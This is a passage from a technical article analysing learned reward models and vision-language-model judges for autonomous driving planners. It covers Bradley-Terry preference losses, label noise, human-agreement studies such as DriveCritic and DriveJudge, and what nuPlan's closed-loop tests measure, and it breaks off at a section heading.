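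| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 12.0 | 10.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Each update raises the preferred scene's score relative to the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability. That factor is 0.18 in the first row and 0.82 in the third, so the update is about four and a half times as large for the pair in the wrong order.

The gap between two scores measures how consistently the judge prefers one scene to the other, not how much better that scene is. If the judge always prefers a gentle stop to both a jerky stop and a crash, the loss pushes both gaps wider without limit. Comparisons between the jerky stop and the crash will put the crash lower, but the loss doesn't determine how much lower. A hand-designed score does, for example by multiplying the whole score by 0 after a collision.

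The gap between two items' scores settles at a definite size only when the judge is inconsistent. If a judge preferred A to B in 80% of repeated comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be log 4, or about 1.4. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general condition for rating a fixed set of items: a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. A perfectly consistent judge can't meet this condition, because the worst item never wins. With consistent labels, the gaps depend on when training stops and how the network is built.

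Which plans the pairs include also matters. If Huang and colleagues drew their 50 pairs at random from the 496, about one plan in each situation would appear in no comparison. The network can still score that plan by applying what it learned from similar ones, but the score is a prediction about an unfamiliar scene. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), existing theory on deep networks doesn't directly apply to such predictions.

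### Preferences that don't fit

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits of the Bradley-Terry loss, and at least three of them matter for driving. The loss doesn't allow for ties, but Gen-Drive's prompt lets GPT-4o declare one. Huang and colleagues don't explain what they did with these answers. The simplest option is to drop them, but then the evaluator gets no examples of differences that don't matter.

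The loss also combines every quality into one number, so an engineer can't tell from a low score whether the plan is dangerous, uncomfortable or merely slow.

Finally, it assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If A beats B with probability 0.82 and B beats C with probability 0.73, the score gaps are 1.5 and 1.0. The gap between A and C is then 2.5, so A must beat C with probability 0.92. But a judge who looks mainly at progress in one pair and at comfort in another may prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, so the learned scores are a compromise between the conflicting labels.

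A consistent bias can do more harm than an inconsistent one because it doesn't make the labels conflict. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference, such as one for familiar formats or concise answers. The same would be true of a preference for curving paths in driving. The evaluator could fit every label, and its low training loss would not reveal the bias.

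### Why no score means "safe"

The last row of the table has scores ten points higher than the first, with the same probability and the same loss. Both scenes in a Gen-Drive comparison come from the same starting situation, so one can add any constant to all the scores in that situation without affecting the fit:

R′(scene) = R(scene) + c(starting situation)

A constant added to every score for the same starting situation cancels when two scores are compared, and it can differ between situations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the general result for language models, where the prompt takes the place of the starting situation. Two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

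An evaluator can give the same score to a good plan in one situation and to the least bad of several terrible plans in another. Suppose the road is clear in the first situation, and the evaluator gives a smooth plan 2.0 and a jerky plan 0.5. In the second, a child has run into the road and every plan the generator offers ends in a collision. The evaluator could give 2.0 to the plan with the mildest collision and 0.5 to the plan with the worst, and these scores would also fit the labels.

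In practice the scores are probably less arbitrary than this, because the same network scores every situation. If it has learned to give lower scores to overlapping vehicles in one situation, it will probably do so in others. But the labels don't enforce or test this consistency.

The constant doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because adding the same amount to all sixteen scores leaves the winner unchanged. But it also means that Gen-Drive's evaluator has no score below which the car should reject every plan, so an emergency stop like PDM-Closed's would need a separate check.

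It is less clear whether the constant in each situation's scores affects fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues subtract the average score of a batch of 32 generated scenes from each score and divide by the batch's standard deviation. This removes the constant if all 32 scenes start from the same situation, but if the batch mixes situations, a bad plan could get a positive reward simply because its situation has a high constant. They don't specify which kind of batch they used. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that these constants don't change which policy is best when training also penalises departures from the original model, but it says that leaving them in can make learning unstable.

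### Learning from what drivers did

Several other methods also produce a learned reward for driving, and they differ mainly in where the labels come from.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recordings of human driving, without a judge, and looks for a reward that would make that driving a sensible choice. A recording shows what the driver did but not which alternatives they rejected, so the method needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares the human's choice with all the alternatives at once.

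Engineers often still design the form of the reward by hand, for instance as a weighted sum of speed, jerkiness and distance to other cars, and use the data only to set the weights. Huang and colleagues object that such assumptions may not match what people prefer in varying conditions. Learning from recorded driving also treats the driver's bad habits as evidence of good driving.

The reward is not unique here either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that behaviour of this exponential kind determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. The first adds reward when the car reaches a state and removes it when the car leaves. The second moves reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same.

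### Training on preferences without an evaluator

*Direct Preference Optimization* also introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which trains a model on preferences without building a separate evaluator. DPO uses the same loss as Gen-Drive but replaces R with β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an output, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a constant. An output's score therefore measures how much more likely training has made it.

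Xu and colleagues apply this to driving. Their planner generates twelve trajectories, a VLM picks the best, and the winner is paired with each of the other eleven. The pairs don't show how the losers rank against each other. Collision and off-road checks don't decide any of the pairs, so the labels contain more of the VLM's judgement, and more of its mistakes, than the labels in Gen-Drive.

Gen-Drive trains a separate network as its evaluator, so it can use the evaluator's scores both to choose plans while driving and to fine-tune the planner. *DriveReward* incorrectly describes this evaluator as trained by DPO.

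### Networks that copy a formula

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) say in *IRL-VLA* that they learn their reward by inverse reinforcement learning, but their method is quite different from the one above. Their "reward world model" takes camera images and a trajectory and predicts eight of the nine terms in EPDMS. It is trained to match the true values, which NAVSIM's simulator calculates. The network therefore learns to predict the results of a hand-designed formula, and all of that design is still present in its training labels.

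The network estimates the formula's result from current camera images, whereas the formula needs to know where the other road users will be. Using the network also removes the need to run a simulator during fine-tuning. To give the network a wide range of examples, Jiang and colleagues collected trajectories from every stage of noise removal, used sets of 32 to 8,192 typical human trajectories, and started the car from several positions in each scene.

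Their results show how a learned reward can differ from the metric it imitates. Fine-tuning against the reward world model raised EPDMS from 74.4 to 74.9 on the real scenes in NAVSIM's hard test set. Progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, but the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.3 to 96.9. Extended comfort, which they left out because it needs two simulations per scene, fell from 76.0 to 72.4.

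The printed reward formula may explain part of this. It adds all eight predicted terms, whereas EPDMS multiplies by the collision term. If the training code follows the printed formula, the planner could offset a collision with more progress, a trade-off that EPDMS is meant to prevent.

Many recent planners use a network of this kind. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) predicts a rule-based teacher's scores and combines them with the benchmark's weights. *RAPiD* (2026) trains a critic on a modified PDM score and uses it for best-of-N selection. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) focuses on the training examples, shifting the human's trajectory sideways and lengthways by amounts that suit each scene, but its labels still come from the benchmark's software. If the formula gives a higher score to the car that waits behind the double-parked van, a network that reproduces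 the formula perfectly will too.

### Reward models that write their scores

*DriveReward*, a June 2026 project from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV, seems to depart further from hand design. Its reward model is itself a VLM, with about a billion parameters. It receives a front-camera image, the navigation command, the car's speed and acceleration, and a trajectory. It writes out its reasoning, then gives scores on seven dimensions.

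Most of the labels, however, come from the PDM simulator. The table shows each label's source and how well the trained model reproduced it on 5,000 test samples.

| Dimension | Source of the label | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | PDM simulator | 80.6% correct |
| Drivable area | PDM simulator | 81.2% correct |
| Progress | PDM simulator | average error of 0.23 |
| Time to collision | PDM simulator | not included |
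| Comfort | PDM simulator | not included |
| Command following | hand-written rule | 99.9% correct |
| Legality | Qwen3.5, a larger VLM | 97.6% correct |

The command-following rule compares where the trajectory ends with where the human driver's ended. If the two endpoints are too far apart sideways, the score is 0. The rule penalises a car that misses its exit, but it could also penalise a reasonable lane change the human didn't make.

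Only the legality labels depend on a VLM's judgement, and their scale is hand-designed. Running a red light scores 0, crossing a solid line scores 0.5 and anything else scores 1. Qwen3.5 judges whether a violation happened, but not whether it was justified. A car that crosses a solid line to pass the van therefore scores 0.5 for legality, even if the other lane is clear.

The model does worst on the dimensions that matter most for safety. It is wrong about collisions in nearly one sample in five, though it still does much better than the best VLM tested without special training, which is 64.2% accurate. These errors may be partly due to the model having only a front camera, so it can miss a car coming from the side. Its 97.6% accuracy on legality is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answers are Qwen3.5's own labels and violations are so rare that a model could score well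 by nearly always answering that the plan is legal.

Writing out the reasoning seems to help, since accuracy on collisions fell from 80.6% to 71.3% without it. Qwen3.5 wrote the reasoning used in training, and it was given the simulator's scores and images with collision points marked. The smaller model therefore learned to explain the formula's outputs as well as predict them.

*DriveReward* argues that preferences alone can't train a good driving evaluator, because driving has explicit standards such as not hitting anything. This is a fair criticism of a single score with no fixed zero point. Separate scores for collisions and legality have fixed meanings, so an engineer can set a threshold on each, but someone has to define each dimension in advance.

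### Changing what a VLM decides

Some methods still use a VLM but have it output something other than a score. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains one to pick the better of two trajectories, with some of the training labels coming from GPT-5. Choosing among sixteen plans this way would take at least fifteen comparisons.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Gen-Drive, uses no preference labels. During training, a VLM measures how closely a bird's-eye image matches written descriptions of good and bad driving situations. When a detector finds something safety-critical, a larger VLM assesses the risk. The reward combines both results with terms for the vehicle's state. Engineers still specify what good driving is, partly through the written descriptions.

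Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, use a VLM to decide which hand-written rules apply. The VLM looks at the scene and gives each of seven EPDMS rules a relevance g between 0 and 1. The score is then a weighted average:

score = sum of (g × weight × rule score) / sum of (g × weight)

In the case of the van, the VLM can set the relevance of lane keeping to 0, so passing incurs no penalty under that rule. It learns this from human judgements. Sun and colleagues asked annotators whether a driver's behaviour was reasonable in its context. If the annotator said yes but a rule gave a low score, they labelled that rule irrelevant to the scene. This resembles the human filter in EPDMS, except that the trained VLM doesn't need a recording of what a person did.

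Asking whether one drive is reasonable also gives the labels an absolute meaning, which Gen-Drive's comparisons lack. But the rules are still hand-written. The VLM can switch them on or off to fit the situation, but it can't supply a missing one, such as a rule about fire when a burning vehicle blocks the road.

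## Whether rules and vision-language models agree with human judgement

Two of the five premises behind Gen-Drive concern human judgement. One is that hand-designed scores misrank driving in ways that matter, and the other is that labels made with a VLM's help agree with a competent driver's judgement. Researchers can test both by asking people to judge the same driving. Two projects have done this with large sets of examples, *DriveCritic* in October 2025 and DriveJudge, by Sun and colleagues, in June 2026. Both came from the chipmaker NVIDIA and share two authors, so they aren't fully independent.

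### How EPDMS marks good drivers

If a formula captures good driving, good drivers should score close to the maximum. *DriveCritic* reports that the trained drivers recorded in NAVSIM average 0.90 on EPDMS in the test scenes. They score 1.00 for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and time to collision, but only 0.87 each for progress and lane keeping.

Some of the shortfall in progress shows only that the driver was slower than PDM-Closed. The low-scoring scenes are more informative, because drivers in them often moved slightly out of the lane for a good reason, such as a stopped vehicle, or slowed down when the situation called for caution.

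These figures must come from EPDMS without its human filter, because the lane-keeping score is either 0 or 1 and the filter would have changed every 0 given to a human driver into a 1. The audit's results therefore apply to the formula as a planner would have to use it on the road.

### Pairs that test the formula's weak spots

*DriveCritic* compares rankings on 5,730 pairs, each containing the human driver's trajectory and one from a fixed list of typical trajectories. In a lane-progress pair, one trajectory stays in its lane and the other leaves it but scores at least 0.2 more for progress. Either one may be the human's. In a progress-only pair, the human made slow progress, the alternative scores at least 0.2 more for progress, and both get full marks on everything else.

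In the test set, the annotator preferred the human's trajectory in 608 of 663 lane-progress pairs (92%), but in only 304 of 503 progress-only pairs (60%). Drivers who left the lane usually had a good reason, and for those who stayed in it, leaving would usually have been worse. Slow driving was harder to judge because it was only sometimes prudent.

EPDMS agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of the test pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. On progress-only pairs, where the plans differ only in progress, it always scores the faster plan higher, which matches the annotator's choice in 199 of 503 cases. These figures imply about 43% agreement on lane-progress pairs. There, EPDMS scores the plan that stays in lane higher unless the other plan's progress score is at least 0.4 higher, regardless of what is blocking the road.

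The team looked for scenes where the human had a low mark for lane keeping or progress, which is where EPDMS was most likely to be wrong. The 41.4% therefore doesn't measure EPDMS's accuracy on driving in general. The pairs show that two kinds of misranking occur, but not how common they are.

The test labels also came from one person, the paper's main author, who refined a written guideline while labelling and discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge. This makes the labels consistent, but matching them only shows agreement with one researcher. Sun and colleagues later reviewed the same 1,166 pairs and removed 304 (26%) because they thought neither trajectory was clearly better.

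The team then trained a VLM with seven billion parameters to choose between the two trajectories, and it agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of the test pairs. That is far better than EPDMS, but always picking the human's trajectory would have scored 78%. The VLM may have learned something close to that rule, even though its input doesn't identify the human's trajectory. The human's trajectory always won in the training labels for lane-progress pairs, and a trajectory from a fixed list may fit the road less neatly than one somebody actually drove.

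The order of the trajectories also sometimes affected the judge's choice. When the team swapped the order, the judge chose the same trajectory in 81.8% of pairs. Its accuracy was 76.0% in one order and 76.5% in the other, so it was right in both orders on only about 67% of pairs.

### Asking whether driving is reasonable

Each human label in DriveJudge applies to a single drive rather than a pair. Sun and colleagues searched a public collection of more than 300,000 clips for segments where the human driver scored low under the rules, and had people label 10,732 of them. They then cut these segments into two-second windows, which gave 33,577 examples.

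The annotators judged about 85% of the windows reasonable, which means they found most of the human driving that the rules marked down to be fine. This is probably the best evidence for the first premise. But the search again favoured cases where the rules were likely to be wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed with one another.

Sun and colleagues compared judges on 1,083 test examples, 23.3% of which were unreasonable. Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable example higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two reasonable examples score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unreasonable ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the four possible pairings, only 0.6 against 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 75 on a 100-point scale where guessing gives 50.

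The table shows these results, along with accuracy on the filtered *DriveCritic* pairs.

| Judge | AUC on reasonable driving | Accuracy on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7 | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6 | 55.5% |
| *DriveCritic*'s trained judge | not reported | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge-8B | 78.9 | 82.8% |

AUC is useful here because GPT-5.4's failure isn't visible from accuracy alone. If a score above 0.7 counts as "reasonable", GPT-5.4 is right on 76.7% of the examples, but a program that approved everything would do equally well because 76.7% of the examples are reasonable. GPT-5.4's AUC is 48.6, which means its scores barely separate good driving from bad.

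The preference results need more caution. One baseline picks whichever trajectory is closer to the human's, so it always picks the human's own. It scored 70.53%, or 608 of 862 pairs. The human trajectory had won 912 pairs before the filtering, so it had won all 304 pairs that Sun and colleagues removed.

The human also won exactly 304 progress-only pairs. If those are the pairs that were removed, the faster plan wins every remaining progress-only pair, and a judge could get them all right by always choosing the plan with more progress. EPDMS does this, which would explain why its accuracy rose from 41.4% to 56.5%. DriveJudge was trained on pairs filtered the same way, which may have given it an advantage over the older judge. The GPT-5 figure is identical to the one for the unfiltered pairs, so it may not be comparable with the others.

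DriveJudge's training also shows that recognising reasonable driving is a different skill from ranking two plans. After training on human labels of reasonableness, the smaller DriveJudge model chose the preferred plan in only 58.8% of the preference pairs, little better than EPDMS. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs raised this to 80.6%. Gen-Drive needs the ability to rank plans, because most of its sixteen candidates should be reasonable.

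Whether the formula's mistakes matter depends partly on how it is used. Sun and colleagues graded eight versions of recent planners with both the EPDMS formula and DriveJudge. All eight scored higher with DriveJudge (0.88 to 0.92, compared with 0.82 to 0.87), but only the planners in third and fourth place swapped, and their DriveJudge scores differed by just 0.001. On a broad test, the scenes where context matters may be too few, or may affect every planner too similarly, to change the ranking. A planner can still have a problem, such as getting stuck behind a van, even if its rank is correct.

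### Letting the VLM choose the rules

DriveJudge's VLM selects which hand-written rules apply, and ordinary code calculates their scores from the positions of the vehicles and lanes. The VLM receives four frames in time order, each with the front-camera view beside a bird's-eye view and the trajectory drawn on both. It labels each rule "Useful" or "Questionable". The prompt instructs it to judge only whether the rule is a sensible test in this scene, not whether the car broke it. In the full formula, collisions, drivable area and driving direction are multipliers, as in EPDMS, and a multiplier labelled "Questionable" counts as 1.

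If the VLM waives lane keeping and driving direction for both cars in the earlier double-parked van example, the car that passes scores 1.00. With a comfort weight of 2, the car that waits scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75, because it makes only 40% of the reference progress.

Dividing the work this way lets researchers test the VLM's handling of context separately from its spatial precision. Sun and colleagues compared this method with a VLM that scores the clip directly. The table gives the AUC for each method.

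| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VLM writes the score | 50.1 | 68.7 |
| VLM selects rules and code calculates them | 56.1 | 78.0 |

Exact calculation adds 6 points before training and 9 points after. Training on driving examples improves a VLM's scores, but the VLM still doesn't measure distances as well as code does.

The untrained VLM also did not use context well when selecting rules. Its selection gave an AUC of 56.1, compared with 57.7 for EPDMS, which applies every rule. The VLM helped only after training on thousands of human labels. A trained VLM that writes its own score without exact geometry beat EPDMS by 11 points. On these examples, a trained sense of context improved agreement with human judgement more than precise measurement did, and combining the two worked best.

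The hybrid's formula lets the VLM waive the collision rule, which is a safety weakness. The training labels add a second weakness by marking the collision rule as irrelevant whenever annotators approved a drive that scored badly on it, even though the prompt describes collisions as always critical. A few false collisions in the data could therefore teach the VLM to ignore real ones. Engineers could avoid this by setting the collision rule to always count as useful.

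The other weakness is the fixed list of rules. One published example of unreasonable driving is a car running a red light, but none of DriveJudge's seven rules covers traffic lights. Even when Sun and colleagues selected rules knowing the annotators' verdicts, the resulting scores matched those verdicts only 93.8% of the time.

### Why GPT-5 scores both 82% and 55%

In *DriveCritic*, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 55.2% of all the test pairs when given a general prompt. With specific instructions, it agreed on 82% of the progress-only pairs, and the team used it to label pairs of this kind in the training set.

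Unlike the earlier result, the 82% covers only one kind of pair, and the instructions came from the guideline that the annotator wrote while labelling the test set, so GPT-5 had a description of the annotator's own criteria. The 82% agreement shows that GPT-5 can apply a written standard fairly well, but it may not arrive at that standard by itself.

The team doesn't report GPT-5's accuracy on progress-only pairs with the general prompt, so the two effects are hard to separate. But if the instructions had made no difference, GPT-5's overall average of 55.2% would mean it was right on only about 35% of the lane-progress pairs. That seems low enough to suggest that the instructions helped a good deal.

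Gen-Drive's prompt is closer to the general one. Gen-Drive instructs GPT-4o to rely on its "knowledge of human driving behaviors", with no guidance on when slow driving is prudent or when a car may leave its lane. GPT-4o is also older than GPT-5. If GPT-5 reached 55% with a similar prompt, assuming 82% for Gen-Drive's labels would be generous.

A trained judge can also be less accurate than the labels it learned from. *DriveCritic* labelled its training data by choosing the human trajectory in every lane-progress pair and asking the instructed GPT-5 to judge the rest. On the test set, this method would have been right about 87% of the time, while the judge trained on its labels reached 76%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the labelling method uses information about which trajectory was the human's, and the judge doesn't have that information.

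### Tests with other raters and newer models

Xu and colleagues tested a VLM against a different set of human ratings, from Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025). This dataset contains 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. In each rated scene, people scored three trajectories from 0 to 10, and a planner's trajectory gets a score based on how closely it matches those three.

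Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one of twelve trajectories from a planner. Its choices had an average rating of 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the planner's most probable trajectory. The VLM improved more on distance, with its choices averaging 2.95 metres from the raters' favourite, compared with 3.19 for the planner's. Xu and colleagues argue that the rating understates the gain because once a trajectory is close enough to a rated one, moving closer does not raise its rating. Even so, a gain of 0.07 points is small given the long chain of reasoning that the VLM produced for each scene.

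Training on the VLM's preferences improved a planner more than training on the human raters' preferences did. The planner had first imitated the raters' favourite trajectories and scored 7.84. Further training raised its score to 8.16 with the VLM's preferences and to 8.01 with the raters'. This doesn't show that the VLM judged better than people, because it supplied eleven comparisons per scene while the raters supplied three, and the planner trained on human preferences stayed closer to the raters' favourite trajectory (2.67 metres against 2.88). The result suggests that many mediocre labels can improve a planner that has already learned from good examples.

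Without that first step, the VLM's preferences raised the score from 7.29 to 7.44, but the average distance from the raters' favourite grew from 3.11 to 3.79 metres.

Other tests suggest that geometry is still a problem for VLMs. In *DriveReward*, untrained open VLMs correctly judged whether a trajectory stayed on the drivable area only 59% to 64% of the time. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) found a smaller gap between VLMs and people. The best model answered 57% of basic perception questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for people, although the low human score suggests that the test itself was hard to read.

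*EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) tested newer models on indoor robot navigation. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten, found a valid route to the goal in 41.7% of scenes when the robot was treated as a point. When the robot was 0.6 metres wide, success on the same views fell to 10.0%. The model was much better at judging single locations, with a balanced accuracy of 83.1% for a point and 75.1% for the wide robot. Comparing two driving plans is easier than planning a route, but it also depends on judging clearance at every step, and cars in traffic often have little clearance.

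### GPT-4o's labels in Gen-Drive

In the example that Huang and colleagues print, GPT-4o selects plan B over plan A, which is hard to accept as an exemplary answer. Its output describes plan A as "consistent and straightforward" but marks it down for staying mostly straight in dense traffic, and rates plan B favourably as "more dynamic".

Most passengers would read the description of plan A as praise. A car in dense traffic should change speed or direction when something requires it, and otherwise drive predictably to help other drivers. Plan B may still have been the better choice, for example if a car ahead was braking. But GPT-4o treats the movement itself as evidence that the car is responding to something.

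The list of waypoints in the prompt may have encouraged this. *DriveCritic* also tried putting coordinates in the prompt but found that drawing the trajectories on a map was more reliable.

Huang and colleagues call GPT-4o's evaluations reasonable, but they report no rate of agreement with human judges. They also don't mention repeating comparisons with the plans in the opposite order, which would have exposed the kind of inconsistency that affected *DriveCritic*'s judge. Having people label 400 of the pairs that GPT-4o decided would have taken little work and measured the agreement rate to within about four or five percentage points. The second premise is therefore untested for Gen-Drive, and the results for newer VLMs with general prompts give little reason to assume it.

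### What wrong labels do to an evaluator

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose every careful driver prefers scene A to scene B, but the labeller gets any pair wrong with probability e. If the evaluator's score gap is d, the average loss is:

loss = −(1 − e) × log σ(d) − e × log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − e, where d is the gap and e is the labeller's error rate, so the best-fitting gap is d = ln((1 − e)/e). For a labeller with 82% accuracy, this is ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.5. If errors are equally likely on every pair, no pair can have a larger best-fitting gap, even when the right answer is obvious. At 55.2% accuracy, the limit falls to about 0.2.

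Random errors shrink large gaps more than small ones. The table shows the best-fitting gap for pairs on which careful drivers agree to different degrees.

| Drivers who prefer A | Gap with perfect labels | Gap with 18% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.5 |

The gap in the last row is more than five times the gap in the second row when labels are perfect, but less than three times when they contain errors. The errors therefore make the evaluator distinguish less clearly between a serious mistake and a matter of taste. Gen-Drive is partly protected from this because GPT-4o's errors don't affect the pairs that the collision and off-road checks settle.

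Random labelling errors don't change the expected order of the scenes as long as the labeller is right more than half the time. Best-of-N selection uses only that order, so these errors do little harm if there are enough labels. At 82% accuracy, a majority vote of seven independent labels is right about 98% of the time. At 55.2%, the same reliability requires roughly 370 labels. Training an evaluator on many comparable scenes has an effect similar to voting, which may be why the VLM's modestly accurate choices still helped Xu and colleagues train a planner.

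Systematic errors don't average out. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open VLMs yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather and found strong biases. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL each answered about 76% of the questions correctly. But InternVL3 was right 86% of the time when the correct answer was yes and only 67% when it was no, while Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better when it was no. Some models also gave confident driving advice when shown a blank image, so their answers must have come from the wording of the question.

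If GPT-4o chooses a needless swerve over a steady path 80% of the time, the best-fitting score gap between the steady path and the swerve is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.4. The evaluator therefore ranks the steady path below the swerve, and collecting more GPT-4o labels makes this estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

The problem could easily go unnoticed in an overall agreement rate. If these pairs make up a tenth of the data and GPT-4o is right on 90% of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 90% = 83%, about the same as the instructed GPT-5's. To find the reversed ranking, researchers would have to measure agreement separately for each kind of manoeuvre.

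## What nuPlan's closed-loop test measures

Human labels can show whether a scene evaluator ranks plans sensibly, but not whether a car drives better with it. To find that out, Huang and colleagues tested Gen-Drive in nuPlan's simulator. The fifth premise of their argument is that this test can detect better driving. Whether it can depends on what the simulator contains and how its traffic behaves.

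### The recordings

Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. People drove the cars throughout and were told to drive naturally and safely. The team left out heavy rain and night driving because both would have made the labels less accurate, so a nuPlan score doesn't show how well a planner handles either.

The planner receives the positions, sizes and speeds of other road users, so it doesn't have to detect them itself. These come from software that processed the recordings afterwards. That software could look ahead in the recording and didn't have to run in real time, so it is much more accurate than the software in a moving car. Adding realistic errors to the positions lowered the score of UrbanDriver, a planner trained by imitation, only from 0.67 to 0.64. Traffic lights are the main exception to this near-perfect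 perception. nuPlan infers their colours, and it was right 68.7% of the time on about 1,000 hand-labelled frames.

nuPlan includes camera and laser data for only 128 of its 1,282 hours, which makes planners that need images harder to test. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to adapt nuPlan's test procedure to supply camera images to *VLMPlanner*, which combines a fast planner with a VLM that looks at those images.

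To find interesting moments in so much driving, Karnchanachari and colleagues wrote database queries for 73 scenario types, such as changing lanes or waiting for a pedestrian to cross. They graded the 2023 nuPlan challenge on 14 of these types, and the main test sets still use those 14.

### One simulated drive

A closed-loop simulation starts from a recorded moment and runs for fifteen seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. Each of the 150 steps works like this:

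1. The planner supplies a trajectory based on the current state of the traffic.
2. A controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. Planners may submit any sequence of positions, even one that no car could drive, so nuPlan requires this step to prevent cheating.
3. A bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel, calculates where those commands put the car a tenth of a second later.
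4. The simulator moves everyone else, and the next step begins from the new positions.

In non-reactive traffic, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, which is called log replay. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. The scoring formula therefore doesn't penalize rear-end collisions, but it still penalizes some other collisions that log replay causes.

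In reactive traffic, IDM controls the other vehicles. Each one follows the centre of its lane, so it can brake for the ego vehicle but can't swerve or change lanes. This is still the standard set-up, and *DriveAnchor* (2026) uses nuPlan's official IDM configuration for its reactive results.

Pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording in both modes, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. A pedestrian who crossed safely behind the human driver's car may therefore walk into the planner's car if it is slower. Jaeger and colleagues show their own planner hitting replayed pedestrians and leaving the road while trying to avoid them. In reactive traffic, they found that other vehicles regularly blocked the road, which lowered the planner's progress score.

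### Predicting the driver and driving the car

In nuPlan's open-loop test, the car follows the human driver's recorded path regardless of the planner's output. The score compares each planned trajectory with the human's over the next three, five and eight seconds. The table gives the results for Karnchanachari and colleagues' four baseline planners on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Method | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
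|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple planner | straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM planner | lane centreline, with speed set by the gap ahead | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster planner | imitation from a picture of the map and traffic | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver | imitation from lists of map elements and road users | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver's open-loop score is three times the IDM planner's, but the IDM planner drives better. UrbanDriver's low closed-loop scores are concentrated in certain situations. Behind a long vehicle, it scores 0.95 in open loop and 0.99 in non-reactive closed loop. At the start of a right turn, it scores 0.87 in open loop but 0.14 in non-reactive closed loop.

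Covariate shift is the likely reason, because only the open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path before each new plan. The IDM planner always has a centreline to return to, but it too does poorly on right turns, scoring only 0.33.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, because a similar formula controls the cars around it. The planner leads UrbanDriver by 0.05 in non-reactive traffic and 0.09 in reactive traffic, which is consistent with such an advantage.

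A planner's closed-loop score can't be predicted from its imitation error, even among planners of the same design. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained planners several times with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Copies of the same planner had nearly identical open-loop losses but clearly different closed-loop scores.

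### Four test sets

Val14, the most common test set, has up to 100 simulations from each of the 14 scenario types. Li and colleagues list 98 of standing still in traffic but only 14 of driving behind a long vehicle. The overall score is an average over simulations, so those that begin with the car stationary in a queue account for nearly 9% of it.

According to *CarPlanner* (2025), Reduced Val14 has 318 simulations, and Test14-random has 261, chosen at random from the same 14 types. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes Test14-hard as a set of rarer situations, and its reported success rates imply that the set has 272 simulations. The table shows how one unchanged planner, PDM-Closed, scores on each set.

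| Test set | Simulations | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 1,118 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Reduced Val14 | 318 | 91.2 | – |
| Test14-random | 261 | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| Test14-hard | 272 | – | 75.2 |

The same PDM-Closed planner scores 1.6 points lower on reduced Val14 than on Val14. A new planner that scored 92 on reduced Val14 would therefore be ahead of PDM-Closed, even though 92 is below PDM-Closed's best-known score.

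Scores from reactive and non-reactive traffic aren't interchangeable either, and no fixed correction could convert one into the other. On Test14-random, PDM-Closed scores 1.6 points higher in reactive traffic than in non-reactive traffic. On Val14, PLUTO without its rule-based selection step scores nearly 11 points lower in reactive traffic.

Huang and colleagues tested Gen-Drive only on reduced Val14 in non-reactive traffic, so its scores are comparable only with others from the same scenarios and traffic mode. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) reports results for its planner on Val14, Test14 and Test14-hard in both reactive and non-reactive traffic.

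### How a recorded human scores

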